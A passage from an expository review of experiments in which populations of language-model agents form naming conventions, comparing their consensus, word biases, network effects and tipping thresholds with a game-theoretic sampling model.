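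All agents in a group ran on the same model, and groups reached a consensus on one letter with each of the four models. Groups running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about round 15, while those running on the older Llama 2 70B took longer. In the team's later papers, a round has as many meetings as there are agents, so each agent would have had about 30 meetings by round 15. Consensus also emerged among 200 agents, with all 26 letters available, and with other memory lengths.

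With two letters, this is the standard game with u = 1, because matching on either letter is worth the same. Pairing is random, so an agent's last five partners are close to a random sample of five. However, the information is slightly out of date, and agents in a group of 24 often meet again. In the sampling model, agents who see five others follow the majority when u = 1, and the population settles on one action. The experiments fit this prediction, but a group of 24 would also reach consensus by pure copying.

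Critics have argued that such results can't be distinguished from models repeating what they learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how these populations behave in an established experimental setting. Ashery and colleagues had also found consensus with random six-character strings as names and with two other prompts. The comparison with the sampling model depends only on how agents respond to their memories, but a response learned from descriptions of this game might not carry over to other tasks.

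### From memory to choice

Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 responded to its first few meetings when choosing between the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, it chose M 51 per cent of the time. After one meeting, it chose its partner's letter at least 95 per cent of the time, much like a newcomer who sees one agent. After meeting two partners who had both chosen the same letter, it chose that letter about 99 per cent of the time or more.

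When the two partners had chosen different letters, either letter was a best response. The agent's choice then depended on details that the sampling model leaves out.

| Agent's own two choices | Partners' two choices | Agent then chose M |
|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M, Q | 55% |
| M, M | M, Q | 16% |
| M, Q | Q, M | 85% |
| Q, Q | Q, M | 94% |

In the first two rows, the partners behaved identically, but the agent's own past choices changed its response. In three of the four rows, it usually followed the more recent partner, which would be reasonable for a player told that it had only one partner.

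The first and third rows are mirror images. If the model treated the letters alike, it would have chosen M 45 per cent of the time in the third row, not 85 per cent. Averaged over the four rows, it chose M 62 per cent of the time. Suppose agents remembered only two meetings, settled ties this way and otherwise followed their partners. Then

w(p) = p² + 0.62·2p(1 − p),

where p is the share choosing M. This exceeds p whenever both letters are in use, so M would always take over. A slight preference in ties can therefore have the same effect as a higher payoff.

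Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested whether agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash best respond over a whole game. At every memory length, a rule of best responding, with some error, to partners' remembered choices predicted behaviour better than a rule of favouring the letter with the highest average payoff so far. This supports action sampling over payoff sampling. However, the prompt included an instruction to work out which letter was most likely to succeed, which may have encouraged agents to best respond.

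Language-model agents don't always play a best response. Ashery and colleagues report that agents sometimes accepted a loss to hold down the other player's score. They also examined a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions. After two meetings in which it and its partners had all chosen the same name, it chose that name again only 61 to 78 per cent of the time.

The wording of a prompt can also determine whether a group agrees. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a listener sees its own list of words and one proposed word. If it answers yes, both agents discard all their other words. A group of 150 Phi-3 14B agents, at the least random setting, had still not agreed after 175,000 meetings. These agents rejected about a quarter of the proposed words that were already on their lists.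 But the question in the prompt was whether to add the word to the list, so "no" was a sensible answer when the word was already there.

### Which word wins

If agents treated two letters alike, each letter would win about half of the runs. In 40 runs with each model, using the letters Q and M, M won every time with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 times with Llama 2 and 26 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chance could plausibly explain the Claude 3.5 Sonnet result, but not the others. Agents with empty memories chose M about half of the time, so most of M's advantage came from how agents responded to meetings. But when all 26 letters were available, Llama 3 agents strongly preferred A even before their first meeting, and their groups settled on it.

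Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that such advantages decide the outcome in large groups. For each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five meetings, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words, then simulated large populations from these probabilities. Chance early choices can decide the outcome in a small group, but above a certain size the same word wins every run that reaches consensus. This required only two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White".

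Group size has a similar effect when agents earn nothing for agreeing. In Tanaka (2026), *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, groups of eight GPT-4o agents settled on either "Dog" or "Cat", whereas groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". In experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the total number of meetings needed for consensus grew roughly with the square of the group's size, so each agent in a group ten times as large needed about ten times as many. Copying produces this pattern because only chance moves the group towards agreement. In Ashery and colleagues' game, larger groups needed about as many rounds as smaller ones, which is closer to majority rule, where a small lead grows by itself. That game rewarded agents for matching, which may explain the difference, but the prompts and most of the models differed too.

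### Lasting disagreement with equal memories

Large populations of Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", even though every agent remembered five meetings. Flint and colleagues calculated that both conventions are unstable for "less" and "more", and that one is unstable and the other borderline for "old" and "young".

This is consistent with the theorem that equal sample sizes lead to coordination, because the theorem assumes best responses. With u = 1, an agent that remembers one partner using a rare word and four using the common one should choose the common word. For both conventions to be unstable, agents must often choose the rare word instead. Each word an agent hears stays in its memory for its next five meetings. If we ignore the influence of agents' own past choices, a rare word spreads when agents who have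 heard it once repeat it in more than a fifth of those meetings.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed agents with the same choice probabilities on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. With "old" and "young", every run reached consensus when each agent met only the same four neighbours, and none did when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before each meeting. Fixed neighbours were necessary to end a split here, whereas in Brocas and Carrillo's example they preserved one. With "less" and "more", fixed neighbours led to consensus in only a tenth of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with more agents.

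For most other word pairs, random meetings led to consensus, and having few neighbours usually delayed it. QwQ-32B populations of 10,000 took 1.3 to 12 times as long to reach consensus when each agent had four neighbours as with random meetings, but at most 1.8 times as long with 16. With GPT-4o, the network could also change which word won. Among 100,000 agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run with random meetings and "he" won every run with four fixed neighbours.

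### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents, who always choose the other letter, it takes to overturn an established convention.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 70B** | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

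The zero means that a group of Llama 3.1 agents switched away from Q with no committed agents in the group, even though every agent remembered only meetings in which both players chose Q. This can't happen in the sampling model without errors.

The sampling model is a benchmark for the other figures. If the uncommitted agents follow the majority of their last five partners, a large population switches once about 16.5 per cent of agents are committed to the other word. With a memory of three, which Ashery and colleagues used for Llama 3 in this test, the threshold is about 11 per cent. The threshold rises towards 50 per cent as memories get longer.

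Passaro and colleagues measured thresholds for 10,000 agents that met at random and had memories of five. The median share needed to overturn the favoured word was 17 per cent for GPT-4o, 24 per cent for Llama 3.1, 29 per cent for Phi-4 and 44 per cent for QwQ-32B. Only GPT-4o was close to the benchmark. The median share needed to overturn the less favoured word was 10 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.1, whereas the sampling model with u = 1 predicts the same threshold in both directions. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found an even wider gap between two emotion words in a population running on a DeepSeek model. A committed group of 3 per cent could change the convention in one direction, but reversing the change took more than 63 per cent.

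Below the threshold, committed agents keep some mismatches going indefinitely because, unlike agents with small samples, they never learn.

### Longer memories

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared memories of two, five and ten meetings in 432 runs. In each run, 16 agents with memories of the same length chose among ten letters, and each met only its three fixed neighbours. The "decentralised" networks had short paths between agents, while the "centralised" ones had tighter clusters or longer paths. After 1,600 meetings, or about 200 per agent, the share of meetings that ended in a match was as follows.

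| Meetings remembered | Decentralised networks | Centralised networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Longer memories also left more letters in use. In decentralised networks, the number of letters stopped changing after 419 meetings with a memory of two and after 615 with a memory of ten. In centralised networks, it stopped changing much sooner, after 190 meetings instead of 926, but clusters often settled on different letters.

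These results don't show what larger samples would do in a well-mixed population. An agent with three neighbours and a memory of ten sees each neighbour about three times, so a longer memory adds older choices by the same agents rather than choices by more agents. Tanaka instead varied the amount of information by having GPT-4o speakers send several labels at once. With m labels, the early movement towards agreement was about 1/m as fast. But all the labels came from one speaker, and agents had no reward for matching.

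### Mixing short and long memories

None of these studies mixed agents with short and long memories, the case in which the theory allows stable miscoordination. They also did not combine different language models in one population. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert leave mixed populations to future work.

Simply mixing memory lengths in the existing two-word game would be a poor test. All the rewarded versions give the same reward for a match on either word, so u = 1, the only value at which mixed sample sizes can't sustain a mixture of the two words if agents break ties fairly. Agents that favour one word in ties, as Llama 3.1 did, might still sustain a mixture, but it would then depend on the model's bias.

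A better test would make one word more valuable. If a match on that word earned 175 points, a match on the other still earned 100 and a mismatch still lost 50, u would be 1.5, as in the earlier example of a lasting mixture. Suppose 55 per cent of a large population again saw the choices of two random agents and the rest saw those of 100. The share of agents using the more valuable word should then settle at about 18 per cent, if it starts above zero but below 32 per cent. Researchers could swap which word earns more to separate the effect of payoffs from any bias the model has towards one word.

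In Flint and colleagues' comprehension tests, models did worst at counting how often a player had made a particular choice, even though they had at most five meetings to count. An agent with a long memory might therefore be poorly informed by a list of 100 choices unless the prompt also gave the totals.
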